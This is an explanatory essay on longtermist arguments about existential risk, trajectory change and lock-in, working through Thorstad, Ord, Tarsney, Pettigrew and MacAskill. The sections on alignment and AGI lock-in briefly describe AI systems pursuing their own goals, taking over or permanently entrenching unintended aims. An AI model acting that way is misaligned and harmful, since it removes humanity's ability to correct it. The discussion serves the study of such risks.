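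Economists use similar reasoning to discount future benefits. As *Extinction risk and longtermism* explains, the Stern Review on climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which gives humanity about a 90% chance of surviving a century. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that such discounting can discourage people from trying to prevent extinction. People can offset their own deaths by leaving children behind, but extinction would kill the children too. Anyone who comes to think extinction more likely therefore has a reason to invest less in the future, unless they believe a particular measure would lower the risk. This suggests that campaigns about existential risk could backfire if they frighten people without offering a remedy.

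The value of reducing risk also depends on how long the reduction lasts. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a technical report for Rethink Priorities, extends the model to count in years and allows for reductions of any length. A law restricting computing power for AI might last five years before a new government repeals it, whereas a shield against asteroids could work for thousands. If this century's risk is spread evenly, the five-year law affects only a twentieth of it.

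### If the risk falls after this century

The gain is far larger if humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan called a "time of perils", in which risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level and stay there. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1,000v instead of 5v, so the same 10% cut gains 0.02 × 1,000v, or 20v.

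If the dangerous period lasts N centuries, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

gain = f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

where V is the expected value of the safe period once humanity reaches it. The first term is the value gained during the dangerous period and can never exceed v. The second comes from the better chance of reaching safety, and it shrinks quickly as N grows because humanity has to survive all the other dangerous centuries as well. With a 20% risk in each of those centuries, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth:

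| Later risk per century | 1 dangerous century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 200v | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

High background risk can lower the value of trajectory change by the same proportion as it lowers the value of reducing risk, so it is not in itself a reason to work on trajectory change instead. Suppose a project made every century from this one on 1% more valuable. If the risk stays at 20%, the future is worth 4v and the project adds 0.04v. If the risk falls to 0.1% after this century, the future is worth 800v and the project adds 8v, which is 200 times as much. The value of the 10% cut in risk also rises 200-fold, from 0.1v to 20v. The cut is worth two and a half times as much as the improvement in both cases, because both gains are proportional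 to the value of the same future.

This holds only if the improvement lasts as long as civilisation does. If it faded after ten centuries, it would still gain almost 0.04v in the dangerous world, where civilisation would rarely last longer than that. In the safer world it would gain only about 0.08v, compared with 20v for the cut in risk. For lasting improvements, an estimate of background risk helps an organisation choose between helping people alive today and working on either survival or trajectory change, but not between those last two.

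### Thorstad's three mistakes

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to well-known estimates of what risk reduction is worth.

The first mistake is to confuse the risk over all time with the risk in one period. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which gives 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10⁸ lives. But to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, humanity would need to keep the risk below about two in a million per century for ten million centuries. A seemingly tiny reduction in the total risk would therefore require an enormous change in the risk per century, mostly long after anyone now alive could help. One generation with a 10% risk would add about as much to the total as a hundred thousand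 generations with a risk of one in a million each.

The next mistake is to ignore background risk when estimating the benefit of reducing one risk. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefit of spending $250 billion on biosecurity. They assumed that the spending would reduce the risk of biological extinction by 1% and that, without extinction, ten billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Their cost per year of life saved ranged from about 13 cents to $1,600, depending on how they estimated the biological risk. Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% a century and assumes that the spending lowers biological risk only in this century, which raises the range to between $250 and $3.1 million. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

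These figures count against the $250 billion programme more than against risk reduction in general. Suppose eight billion people live in every century and the risk stays at 20% for ever. A $1 million project would match the $100 benchmark if it lowered this century's extinction risk by 2.5 in a billion. Nobody can measure such a small change, but it isn't obviously out of reach for a good project. Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk may be quite valuable and denies only that it is astronomically valuable.

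The third problem is that the future population may be much smaller than longtermists assume. They often estimate it from how many people the Earth or the galaxy could support, rather than from how many are likely to be born, as demographers do. Global fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and in many countries it is well below the level that keeps a population stable. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if fertility settles at 1.66 worldwide, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever live. MacAskill's illustration of the future in *What We Owe the Future* has 50 million billion. If Geruso and Spears are right, raising birth rates could matter more than preventing extinction.

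Even fast settlement of space doesn't remove the problem. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, humanity spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and spending a million dollars on survival beats spending it on global health as long as extinction risk stays below about 1.3% a century. If settlers instead spend a thousand years filling each planet before moving on, as Thorstad supposes, the threshold drops to about 0.15%.

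The criticism based on projected fertility is the weakest of these, because it assumes that the habits of the last few decades will continue for thousands of years. Some groups may keep having large families, though Thorstad replies that fertility is falling in those groups too and that children often don't follow their parents' habits. As Thorstad points out, digital minds programmed to value expansion might multiply much faster than humans.

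### How likely is the time of perils?

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect the risk to fall and finds none strong enough. One is that humanity will grow wiser. For example, countries might unite and protect everyone instead of only their own citizens. But India and China each have over 15% of the world's people, so a world government would have less than seven times as many people to protect as either does, whereas the risk in the example above has to fall by a factor of 200.

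The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner offers a better argument. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying, so they should move workers and research into safety until the risk approaches zero. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad's forum summary, makes a similar point and questions whether even a 0.01% risk per century is low. Thorstad thinks Aschenbrenner's argument is among the best available but raises two objections. First, the model treats consumption as the cause of risk, but the risks that worry longtermists most come from technology, and safety research can create dangers of its own, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. Second, the model assumes that societies spend the ideal amount on safety, when each country would rather leave the cost to the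 others.

Space settlement might also protect humanity, since one disaster would rarely strike two planets. *Space settlement and the time of perils* argues that a widely distributed species is more likely to survive. But Ord puts natural risks such as asteroids at only one in ten thousand this century, and an engineered disease or a hostile AI could travel to Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they are probably thousands of years away, and the table shows that a safe period in the distant future is worth little.

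Thorstad sets aside a fourth argument, about AI, as too complicated for one paper. An AI that could kill people on several planets could presumably also protect them if it were safe. And creating such an AI for the first time may be a one-time danger rather than one that returns every century. But Growiec and Prettner (2025) note in *The Economics of p(doom)* that nobody can tell in advance whether transformative AI would raise or lower the risk from other causes. A safe AI might prevent pandemics, but it might also help somebody design one.

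The usual reply to Thorstad is that longtermists don't need to be confident about any of this. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that humanity, having avoided one catastrophe, would reach it before another. Together, these odds make risk reduction only a hundred times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future could hold 10⁵² happy people.

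The reply also works without multiplying by 10⁵², which raises the problem of fanaticism, where tiny chances of huge gains outweigh everything else. Someone who is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% for ever, and 10% sure that it will fall to 0.1% after this century, should value the 10% cut at 0.9 × 0.1v + 0.1 × 20v, or about 2.1v. Nearly all of that value comes from the possibility they consider unlikely. To keep the value near 0.1v, Thorstad would have to be almost certain that no safe period is coming soon, and the arguments above don't justify that. A commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post fairly points out that the case for reducing risk then depends on extra claims, such as that some technology could remove nearly all other risks, and that many funders will find these harder to accept than the simple claim that the future is big.

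### Whether the future would be good

All of this assumes that v is positive. If the future would be bad on balance, K₀ is negative and preventing extinction does harm. Suppose K₀ is −10 on the scale where the best feasible future is worth 100. Raising the chance of survival from 80% to 81% then loses 0.1, while raising the value of the future from −10 to −9 gains 0.8. So trajectory change is good whatever the sign of K₀, whereas survival is good only if K₀ is positive. (This counts everything after extinction as zero, and so ignores any other species or aliens that might take humanity's place.)

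The treatment of animals is the most concrete reason to doubt the value of survival. Humans have become much better off over the past few centuries, but the lives of farmed animals have become much worse and their numbers have grown enormously. If people build digital minds that can suffer and treat them the same way, the victims could far outnumber all the animals ever farmed.

Optimists answer that hardly anyone wants animals to suffer. Farmers keep them in bad conditions because it is cheap, and technology could make alternatives cheaper. People also work hard to make their own lives good, and very few pursue suffering for its own sake. If humanity survives, it can discover and correct its mistakes, which it can't do after extinction. This last argument is weaker the less one trusts the people in charge to care. An organisation that shares these doubts should put more money into laws and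 norms for digital minds and animals, and be more selective about survival projects, for instance by avoiding those that would entrench a cruel regime.

Suffering-focused ethics gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. If 95% of the experience in a future were happy and 5% were miserable, with equal intensity, someone who gives suffering ten times the weight of happiness would value that future at 95 − 50, or +45. Someone who gives it twenty times the weight would value it at 95 − 100, or −5. Strict negative utilitarians think that only suffering counts, so they consider any future that contains suffering worse than an empty universe. Critics find this absurd because it means that one headache would outweigh a billion years of happiness.

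Even the strict view gives a real organisation very little reason to promote extinction. Doing so would mean killing people or deceiving them, and nearly everyone else would rightly try to stop it. A failed attempt could also leave the world poorer and more violent, with more suffering. An organisation with this view would do better to leave extinction alone and try to prevent the worst futures, such as permanent tyranny, wars between powerful AI systems and the mass creation of suffering digital minds. Some AI safety work would also help prevent these futures.

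### If only existing people count

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, so extinction is bad only for the people it kills. If eight billion people would each lose 40 years, the figure Bostrom used, lowering the risk of near-term extinction by one percentage point saves 3.2 billion years of life in expectation. At $100 per year of life, that reduction would be worth $320 billion. A project costing $1 million would need to lower the risk by about three in a hundred million to match the best health charities. That is roughly twelve times the reduction it needed when future people counted and the risk stayed at 20% for ever.

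An organisation with this view could therefore still work on pandemics or AI takeover, but it would have to compare each project with ordinary charities. It would have little interest in catastrophes a century away. It would also have less reason to care about trajectory change, because changing history changes who is born, so the people in the better future wouldn't be better off than they would otherwise have been. Broader versions of the view do count such improvements.

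Many people who say there's no reason to create a happy person still think it wrong to create a miserable one. But if future misery counts and future happiness doesn't, survival looks bad again, and the view has much the same practical consequences as suffering-focused ethics. Critics also argue that if a wretched life can be bad for a person who would otherwise never have existed, it is hard to explain why a wonderful life can't be good for one.

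### Pettigrew's argument from risk aversion

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion while accepting that happiness counts as much as suffering. He rejects only the rule that people must maximise expected value. Suppose a birdwatcher can visit either a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has the higher expected value, at 50, but choosing the first seems reasonable.

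The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that allows for such choices. In the version Pettigrew uses, a person raises the probability of getting at least a certain amount of good to a power k. If k is 1, this is ordinary expected value. If k is 1.5, worse outcomes get more weight and better ones less. An even chance then counts as 0.5 to the power of 1.5, or about 0.35, so the birdwatcher would consider the gamble about as good as 35 species for certain.

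Pettigrew applies this to four possible futures, of which the best and worst matter most. In the best, which has a one in 100,000 chance, ten billion people at a time live in extraordinary happiness for a billion years. In the worst, which has a one in ten million chance, the same number suffer just as intensely for just as long. The other two are extinction within a century, which has a 1% chance, and a wide range of middling outcomes. A charity can lower the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, which makes the other three futures proportionally more likely.

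This charity is excellent by expected value, because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But if k is 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls to about 3 in a hundred million, while the weight on the miserable one rises to 15 in a hundred million, nearly five times as much. A moderately risk-averse donor should then prefer a charity that brings about a painless end to humanity. Pettigrew finds that this holds whatever the initial chance of extinction.

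This conclusion depends on the other numbers, however. If the chance of the miserable future were one in a hundred million instead of one in ten million, a donor with a k of 1.5 would favour survival again, and nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. The conclusion also reverses if art, science and love make the happy future about three times as good as its happiness alone would make it, though at a k of 1.6 even eight times would not be enough.

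Pettigrew also argues that everyone should choose this way, including people who don't mind risk, just as the leader of eight roped climbers should turn back if three of them wouldn't accept the danger of going on. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* traces this to Buchak's view that people should avoid risk by default when they choose for others. A commenter on Pettigrew's forum post, *Longtermism, risk and extinction*, accepts the conclusion for risk-averse donors but not for everyone. That seems right, because the climbers exist whatever their leader decides, whereas the choice about extinction determines who will exist, and so whose attitudes to risk there are to respect.

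Pettigrew doesn't want readers to redirect their giving, and even someone who accepts the theory would do better to try to make the miserable future less likely than to hasten extinction. In Pettigrew's model, if both charities also shift the odds towards better futures, a donor with k at 1.5 prefers the one that promotes survival after a small shift, but a donor with k at 2 still doesn't after a much larger one. A risk-averse organisation would therefore judge a survival project partly by the kind of world it would preserve, and would put more into preventing a permanent tyranny than other organisations would.

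## How a trajectory could be changed and whether the change would last

Most improvements to the world fade, and many would have come a little later anyway. An organisation that works on trajectory change has to find the few that would last. To compare improvements, Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value that humanity produces at each moment as a curve over time. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, which equals its average height multiplied by its duration. The value of an action is the area between the curve with the action and the curve without it.

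The picture works with any theory that lets people assign value to particular times and add it up. The value could be happiness alone, or it could include art, knowledge or the environment. But someone who cares about the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live can't use it, because that average can't be divided into yearly amounts. Ord also counts a benefit in the distant future as equal to the same benefit today.

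### Four ways to move the curve

An advancement shifts the whole curve to the left, so that humanity reaches every later stage sooner. If it brings everything forward by one year, humanity skips a year at today's level. If something outside human control sets the end date, such as the death of the sun, humanity also gets an extra year at the final level, and the benefit is the value of that extra year minus the value of the skipped one. But humanity might end because of its own progress, for instance by inventing a technology that kills everyone. The end could then come a year sooner too, and humanity would lose a year at today's level without gaining one at the final level.

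A speed-up squeezes the curve horizontally. With a 1% speed-up, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.

A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every point in time. Saving a species could be a gain, if the species is worth the same each year, however large civilisation grows. An enhancement multiplies the height of the curve by a constant factor. A lasting improvement in moral values might do this, because it would make everything a civilisation did slightly better.

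The table applies Ord's formulas to an invented future that lasts a million years (T). Humanity produces 1 unit of value a year today (v₀), 10 on average (v̄) and 12 at the end (v₁), so the whole future is worth 10 million units.

| Change | Formula | Value in units |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of d = 1 year, end date fixed | (v₁ − v₀) × d | 11 |
| Advancement of d = 1 year, end comes sooner too | −v₀ × d | −1 |
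| Speed-up by a factor k = 1.01, end date fixed | (v₁ − v̄) × (1 − 1/k) × T | about 20,000 |
| Speed-up by a factor k = 1.01, end comes sooner too | −v̄ × (1 − 1/k) × T | about −99,000 |
| Gain of g = 0.01 units a year | g × T | 10,000 |
| Enhancement by a factor m = 1.01 | (m − 1) × v̄ × T | 100,000 |

Reducing existential risk works almost exactly like an enhancement. A project that raises the chance of survival from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, which does as much good as making every moment of the future 1.25% better. Both benefits grow with the length and average value of the future, so an organisation can compare the two percentages without knowing either.

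The value of advancements doesn't grow with the length of the future, which is why they do badly in the table. Bringing everything forward by a year is worth about as much here as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. Ord thinks the improvement in survival is much more achievable, since advancing all progress by a year might take about a year's work from everyone alive. Advancements would do better if value kept growing exponentially until the end, because arriving early would then make every later moment proportionally better. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for very long. If humanity spread through space, physical limits would suggest growth closer to cubic, in line with the volume settled.

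In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord concludes that ignorance about when humanity will end undermines the general case for faster progress. People could study how progress and extinction are connected, or speed up some kinds of progress relative to others. For example, better defensive technology might lower existential risk, and faster moral progress might improve the values that guide the future. Most of the long-term value of such projects comes from these effects, and very little comes from progress arriving sooner.

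Enhancements therefore look like the most serious alternative to working on survival, but Ord tests all these changes by asking whether they would have happened anyway, as the light bulb would have without Edison. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers in any one of them probably only made it arrive sooner. The phonetic alphabet seems to have arisen just once, so its invention may have made more of a permanent difference. Preventing an existential catastrophe passes the test easily, because such a catastrophe is irreversible by definition.

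Ord suggests calling a change "lasting" if it continues for at least a tenth of humanity's future. In the invented example that would be 100,000 years, far longer than any constitution or religion has existed. A 1% enhancement that faded after 1,000 years would be worth at most a few hundred units instead of 100,000, unless those years were much better than average.

### The objection that everything washes out

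Some people think that only extinction makes a lasting difference. They expect the effects of any reform to disappear eventually, because dictatorships fall, countries recover from wars and values keep changing. Some evidence supports this pessimism. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* points out that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, and that it's hard to find anyone who successfully predicted the effects of their actions even a few centuries later. But most studies of "long-term" forecasting cover only about a decade, so they provide little direct evidence about longer periods.

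Tarsney divides the value of a lasting difference into four parts. The new state of the world has to be better than the old one, people have to be able to bring it about, and it has to persist. The old state would also have had to persist if people had not intervened, which Tarsney calls "complement persistence". If a charity persuades a government to protect digital minds by law, a later government could repeal the law, or the next government might have passed it anyway. In both cases, the world ends up the same as if the charity had done nothing.

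Tarsney's name for such later events is "exogenous nullifying events". If they happen at a constant rate r per year, the chance that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). At a rate of 1% a year, an effect has about a 37% chance of surviving a century and about a 0.005% chance of surviving a thousand years. The expected value of a project is then

p × ∫ v(t) × e^(−rt) dt

where p is how much the project changes the chance that the world starts out in the better state, and v(t) is how much better that state is per year at time t. The integral adds up the benefit over all future years, with less weight on later years because something is more likely to have cancelled the effect by then.

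Tarsney uses this to compare two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would produce about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by p, which Tarsney deliberately sets very low. Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

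If humanity stays on Earth at roughly its present size, spending the money on existential risk does more good only if r is below about 1.2 in a hundred million per year. If humanity spreads to other stars, the threshold rises to about 1.35 in ten thousand, the 1.3% a century that Thorstad took as a starting point. The threshold is so much higher because an expanding civilisation has far more to lose in later years. Making r ten times smaller makes the project about ten times as valuable if humanity stays the same size, but can make it ten thousand times as valuable if humanity expands.

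These thresholds depend heavily on Tarsney's cautious estimate of p, the amount by which $1 million could reduce the risk. If p were one in ten billion, and the solar system eventually held a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the threshold for r, the rate of events that would cancel the intervention's effect, would rise to 0.6% a year even without settlement of other stars.

Tarsney chose existential risk as the example because it is the easiest to quantify, but the same equation applies to institutions and values, for which r, the annual rate at which outside events cancel a project's effect, is probably much higher. If extinction or the arrival of some replacement for humanity would cancel any effect at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, a project that saves humanity from extinction would matter for 10,000 years on average. A better constitution could also lose its effect through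 a coup, an amendment or a reform that would have happened anyway. If such events occurred at a rate of 1 in 100 a year, the constitution would matter for only about 99 years on average. In a world of constant size, it would have to do about a hundred times as much expected good per year to match the project that prevents extinction.

But nobody knows what r is, and the average can be misleading. Suppose civilisation will last a million years, and a new constitution has a 99% chance of mattering for about a century and a 1% chance of becoming permanent. Its expected duration is about 10,100 years, nearly all of it from the 1% chance. An organisation can therefore estimate the value of a change by multiplying the improvement by the chance that it becomes permanent, and mostly ignore the value it would have if it didn't last. If a treaty would make the future 5% better for as long as civilisation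 lasts, and has a 1% chance of lasting that long, it is worth about as much as a certain, permanent improvement of 0.05%.

Tarsney likewise finds that uncertainty about r strengthens the case for longtermism, but warns that the case may then depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits. That worry has little force when the probability is 1%, since people insure their houses against less likely losses. It would be a good reason to reject a project whose value depended entirely on a one-in-a-billion chance that its effects would be permanent.

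### What the objection would mean for AI alignment

*Beyond Existential Risk* shows that the washing-out objection, which people sometimes use to defend Maxipok, supports a narrower rule. If only total extinction has permanent effects, an organisation should ignore dictatorship and AI takeover and maximise only the chance that some civilisation descended from humans survives. MacAskill and Assadi call this rule Max-PS.

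Max-PS would remove the long-term case for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend, which Ord listed as the highest priority in *The Precipice*. An AI that killed every human would still leave a civilisation of machines. If everything short of total extinction washes out, the goals of those machines would wash out too, and the far future would be no worse in expectation. A consistent sceptic would move money from alignment to dangers that would leave nobody behind, such as engineered pandemics. (Even those might not be permanent, since another intelligent species could evolve, though Tarsney thinks replacements of any kind would arise no more often than once in a million years.)

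The sceptic could answer that an AI takeover is different because machines can keep the same goals for ever. That's reasonable, but it gives up the objection that nothing lasts. If machines can preserve bad goals indefinitely, they can presumably preserve a constitution or good goals too. Organisations that work on alignment for the sake of the long-term future therefore can't easily use that objection to dismiss trajectory change.

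### Institutions that AGI enforces

MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. One of the two main ways they think it could happen depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially any intellectual work that people can. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that such systems could preserve an institution indefinitely.

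Institutions usually change because the people who run them die, and their successors have different aims or read the old rules differently. An AGI could avoid this in several steps:

1. Somebody with enough power writes a constitution and gives AGI systems the task of enforcing it. The AGI systems could also set up such an order themselves, to serve their own goals.
2. The systems make exact copies of themselves, so that each new generation of officials has the same goals as the last.
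3. They store backups in many places, so that no fire, war or earthquake can destroy the original.
4. They reload the original version from time to time and compare its decisions with those of the current systems. If the current ones have drifted, the original replaces them.

The technical part of this seems fairly plausible, since ordinary computers already copy and check files with almost no errors. The main assumption is political, that the enforcers would be stronger than anyone who might want to remove them. That probably requires either one dominant power or an agreement among all the major ones. If a rival state had equally capable AI, the institution would last only as long as the balance of power between them.

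An attacker who learned how to deceive one exact copy might be able to deceive them all. The original version would also have to judge cases that its makers never imagined. For example, a constitution written for humans might not make clear whether a thousand copies of one mind count as one citizen or a thousand. The original's answer could be stable even if it wasn't what anyone had wanted. If the designers failed to give the enforcers the intended goals, the result could still be permanent, but it would preserve the AI's aims instead of the constitution.

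Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, treats lock-in as one of the weakest parts of that argument. *Weak point in "most important century"* describes the original discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that no in-depth technical report supported it. The work by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman fills some of that technical gap. It is much harder to know whether any group would gain the power to bind its descendants for ever, or would want to use it.

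### Settlers who can defend what they hold

Lock-in could also happen without a single dominant power. AGI might make it possible to settle other star systems fairly soon, and different groups would then divide those systems. *Beyond Existential Risk* suggests that a mature civilisation could defend a star system even against an attacker with far more resources. Attackers would have to cross several light years and then hit specific targets. Defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds, which would be very dangerous to anything moving at a large fraction of the speed of light. They could also threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to take. If this is right, nobody could conquer anyone else, and the first division of space would be permanent.

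A group with 10% of the stars at the start would then still have about 10% a billion years later. This stability makes the early rules so important and supports the argument from divided resources against Dichotomy.

The argument assumes that attackers never find a way round these defences, though nobody has experience of war between stars. It also assumes that settlers have time to build them, but a fleet that arrived soon after the first settlers might find only a few machines and no dust cloud. Ideas and software can also cross space as radio signals, so a group that could repel any fleet might still change sides because of a persuasive message or a cyberattack.

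A more basic limit is that secure borders don't stop a society from changing its own values. A revolution might replace a star system's cruel regime with a kinder one, and the system's owners could also sell or give away part of their territory. To preserve values as well as borders, each group would need something like the AGI-enforced institutions described above. On its own, the defensive advantage makes each group's share permanent, which matters a lot only if the groups' values are also stable.

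### How a ten-year dictatorship could last for ever

Neither mechanism is available yet, but events before AGI could determine who gets to use it. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a dictator who has secure control for only ten years. The dictator uses those years to develop better surveillance and other ways to keep power, which are enough for another twenty. AGI arrives during that time, and the dictator uses it to permanently enforce a regime that might otherwise have been short-lived.

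This affects how an organisation should value work against coups. Suppose that a new dictator has a 30% chance of extending their rule from ten years to thirty, that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving during the extension, and that the dictator then has a 50% chance of gaining control of it. The chance of permanent rule is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 9%. If permanent rule would make the future 40% worse, preventing the coup is worth about 3.6% of the future's value, on top of the ordinary benefit of sparing people ten years of oppression. These numbers are invented, and the 50% chance of gaining control is especially uncertain because AGI might first appear in another country whose government did not want to help the dictator.

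The same reasoning applies to good institutions. A democracy with independent courts needs to last only until AGI arrives, not for a million years, and then make sensible decisions about how to use AGI. If AGI is only a few years away, a reform has little time to decay before then, but also little time to take effect.

### Keeping decisions open

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes proposals that keep options open from proposals that steer towards a better outcome. Both aim for what MacAskill calls "viatopia", a state from which society could guide itself towards a near-best future without having to know in advance what that would be. In this state, existential risk would be very low, people with many moral views could flourish, and society would make major decisions after careful reflection. Viatopia is an attractive target for an organisation that doesn't trust its own view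 of what the best future would look like.

The most ambitious way to keep options open is to slow the development of AGI, for example through international limits on the computing power that companies may use for training. That would give people more time to settle questions that AGI might otherwise settle for them. Only governments could impose such limits, especially the governments of countries with the leading AI companies and chip factories. If one country acted alone, it might simply give another the lead. A charity could help by working out how countries could check each other's compliance.

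Delay alone loses little of the future's value, as Bostrom argued about settling space. In the invented future from the table, a ten-year delay would lose 110 units out of 10 million, so it would be worthwhile if it made the future 0.002% better. The risks during the delay could matter much more. If civilisation faced a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that AGI would have prevented, ten years of delay would lose about 1% of the future's expected value, or 100,000 units. An organisation should therefore compare the benefits of delay mainly with the risks during it, including the risk that somebody seizes power while everyone else is waiting.

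Time limits on treaties, such as the reauthorisation clauses that MacAskill and Assadi propose, would be a more modest step. Legal researchers could draft these clauses, and diplomats could add them when they negotiate a treaty. But good rules would lapse along with bad ones, and a treaty that protected digital minds might expire just when their owners had most to gain from mistreating them. It might be wise to put time limits on permissions to claim or build things, but let basic protections continue until governments choose to change them.

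Preventing a seizure of power would keep more options open than any single treaty, because a dictator could cancel any treaty. MacAskill and Assadi want the institutions that govern AGI to distribute power so that no one country or company is predominant. Legislatures could require several independent bodies to approve military uses of AGI. AI companies could limit what any one executive can order a model to do, and could train models to refuse to help with a coup. People have done some of this constitutional work for centuries, so there is experience to draw on. But distributing power can conflict with delaying AGI, because a pause would be harder to agree on if there were many independent developers.

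### Steering what becomes permanent

Some decisions can't wait, but they can be made better or worse. The character of AI systems is the clearest case, because companies can't release a model without giving it some dispositions. If AI systems come to advise governments, carry out research and enforce laws, small differences in those dispositions could affect an enormous number of decisions. MacAskill and Assadi also hope that AI could help people reflect on their values, perhaps by producing ethical arguments that no human has thought of.

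Only a handful of companies train the leading models, so an outside organisation could have a large effect by persuading one of them. The effect may not last, though, because companies replace their models often. A good disposition in this year's model matters in the long run only if later models inherit it, or if this year's model helps make a decision that is hard to reverse. To apply Ord's test, the organisation would also have to ask whether the company would have made the same change a year later because customers wanted it.

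The first laws on digital minds would determine whether their owners may copy, delete or hurt them, and perhaps whether they can own property or vote. Legislatures and courts would make those laws, but companies could adopt their own standards earlier, and philosophers and scientists could study which systems are likely to be conscious. With no protection, billions of minds might suffer for the convenience of their owners. But if every copy got a vote, whoever could afford the most copies might win every election, and that could be as hard to undo as a lack of protection. This is a good argument for protecting digital minds from cruelty first, which gives nobody political power, and leaving the question of votes until people understand the subject better.

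Rules for space would affect who gets which resources, and so which values have the most influence in the very long term. A temporary ban on claiming other star systems would prevent a race in which the fastest settlers took nearly everything. Later rules could divide the resources among many groups or reserve some for future generations. The governments of the spacefaring countries would have to agree on such rules and control the companies that build the rockets. They may find it easiest to agree early, before anyone knows who would win the race. But the agreement would then have to last until somebody could reach another star, and a country that had pulled far ahead by that time would have a strong reason to break it.

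## Comparing survival with the quality of the future

If some improvements to the future can last, an organisation needs a way to weigh them against work on survival. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell propose one in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025). They approximate the expected value of the future by multiplying two numbers, Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). S is the probability that civilisation avoids an existential catastrophe this century. F is the expected value of the future if no such catastrophe occurs, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

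### Deriving the model

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. They set aside everything before 2100, because longtermists think nearly all the value at stake comes later. Total extinction counts as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. The expected value of the future is then

S × (value if civilisation survives this century) + (1 − S) × (value if it doesn't)

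The second term is roughly zero by definition. The first depends on the probability, L, that civilisation also survives later centuries. A civilisation that gets through this century and dies in a later one achieves very little compared with one that lasts a billion years, so MacAskill and Trammell treat its value as zero too. That leaves S × L × F, where F is the expected value of a future in which civilisation survives throughout.

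They then assume that L is the same whatever people do today. Multiplying every option's value by the same constant doesn't change their ranking, so the options can be compared by S × F alone. They also assume that F is positive, since otherwise survival would do harm.

S and F closely resemble the earlier P and K, except that K included background risk and F does not. This difference doesn't affect an organisation's comparison of survival with a lasting improvement, because background risk reduces the value of both by the same proportion. But the assumption about L could be wrong. Good world institutions might raise F and also make civilisation safer in every later century, and the model would leave out the second benefit.

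In the model, any future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value counts as a failure to survive, because an AI takeover would rarely leave a future of exactly zero value. The best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile of a person's own probability distribution, so they see only a 1 in 10,000 chance of anything better.

### How much room there is for improvement

MacAskill and Trammell illustrate the model with S at 80% and F at 10%, so the future's expected value is 8% of the best feasible future's. Raising S by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1% of the best feasible future's value. Raising F by one point adds 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.8%, which is eight times as much.

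They prefer to compare equal percentage cuts in the two shortfalls. S falls 20 points short of certainty, so a 1% cut in its shortfall raises it to 80.2% and adds 0.02%. F falls 90 points short, so a 1% cut raises it to 10.9% and adds 0.72%, which is 36 times as much. In general,

ratio = [S × (1 − F)] ÷ [F × (1 − S)]

In this example, removing all risk of catastrophe would add only 2% of the best future's value. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would add the same amount.

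The table gives the range of inputs that MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable, with their illustration added.

| S | F | Value of one point of F, relative to one point of S | Value of a 1% cut in F's shortfall, relative to a 1% cut in S's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,801 |

Their best guess for the last column is about 100. The ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Moving S from 95% to 99% multiplies it by about five, and moving F from 5% to 1% multiplies it by about five again.

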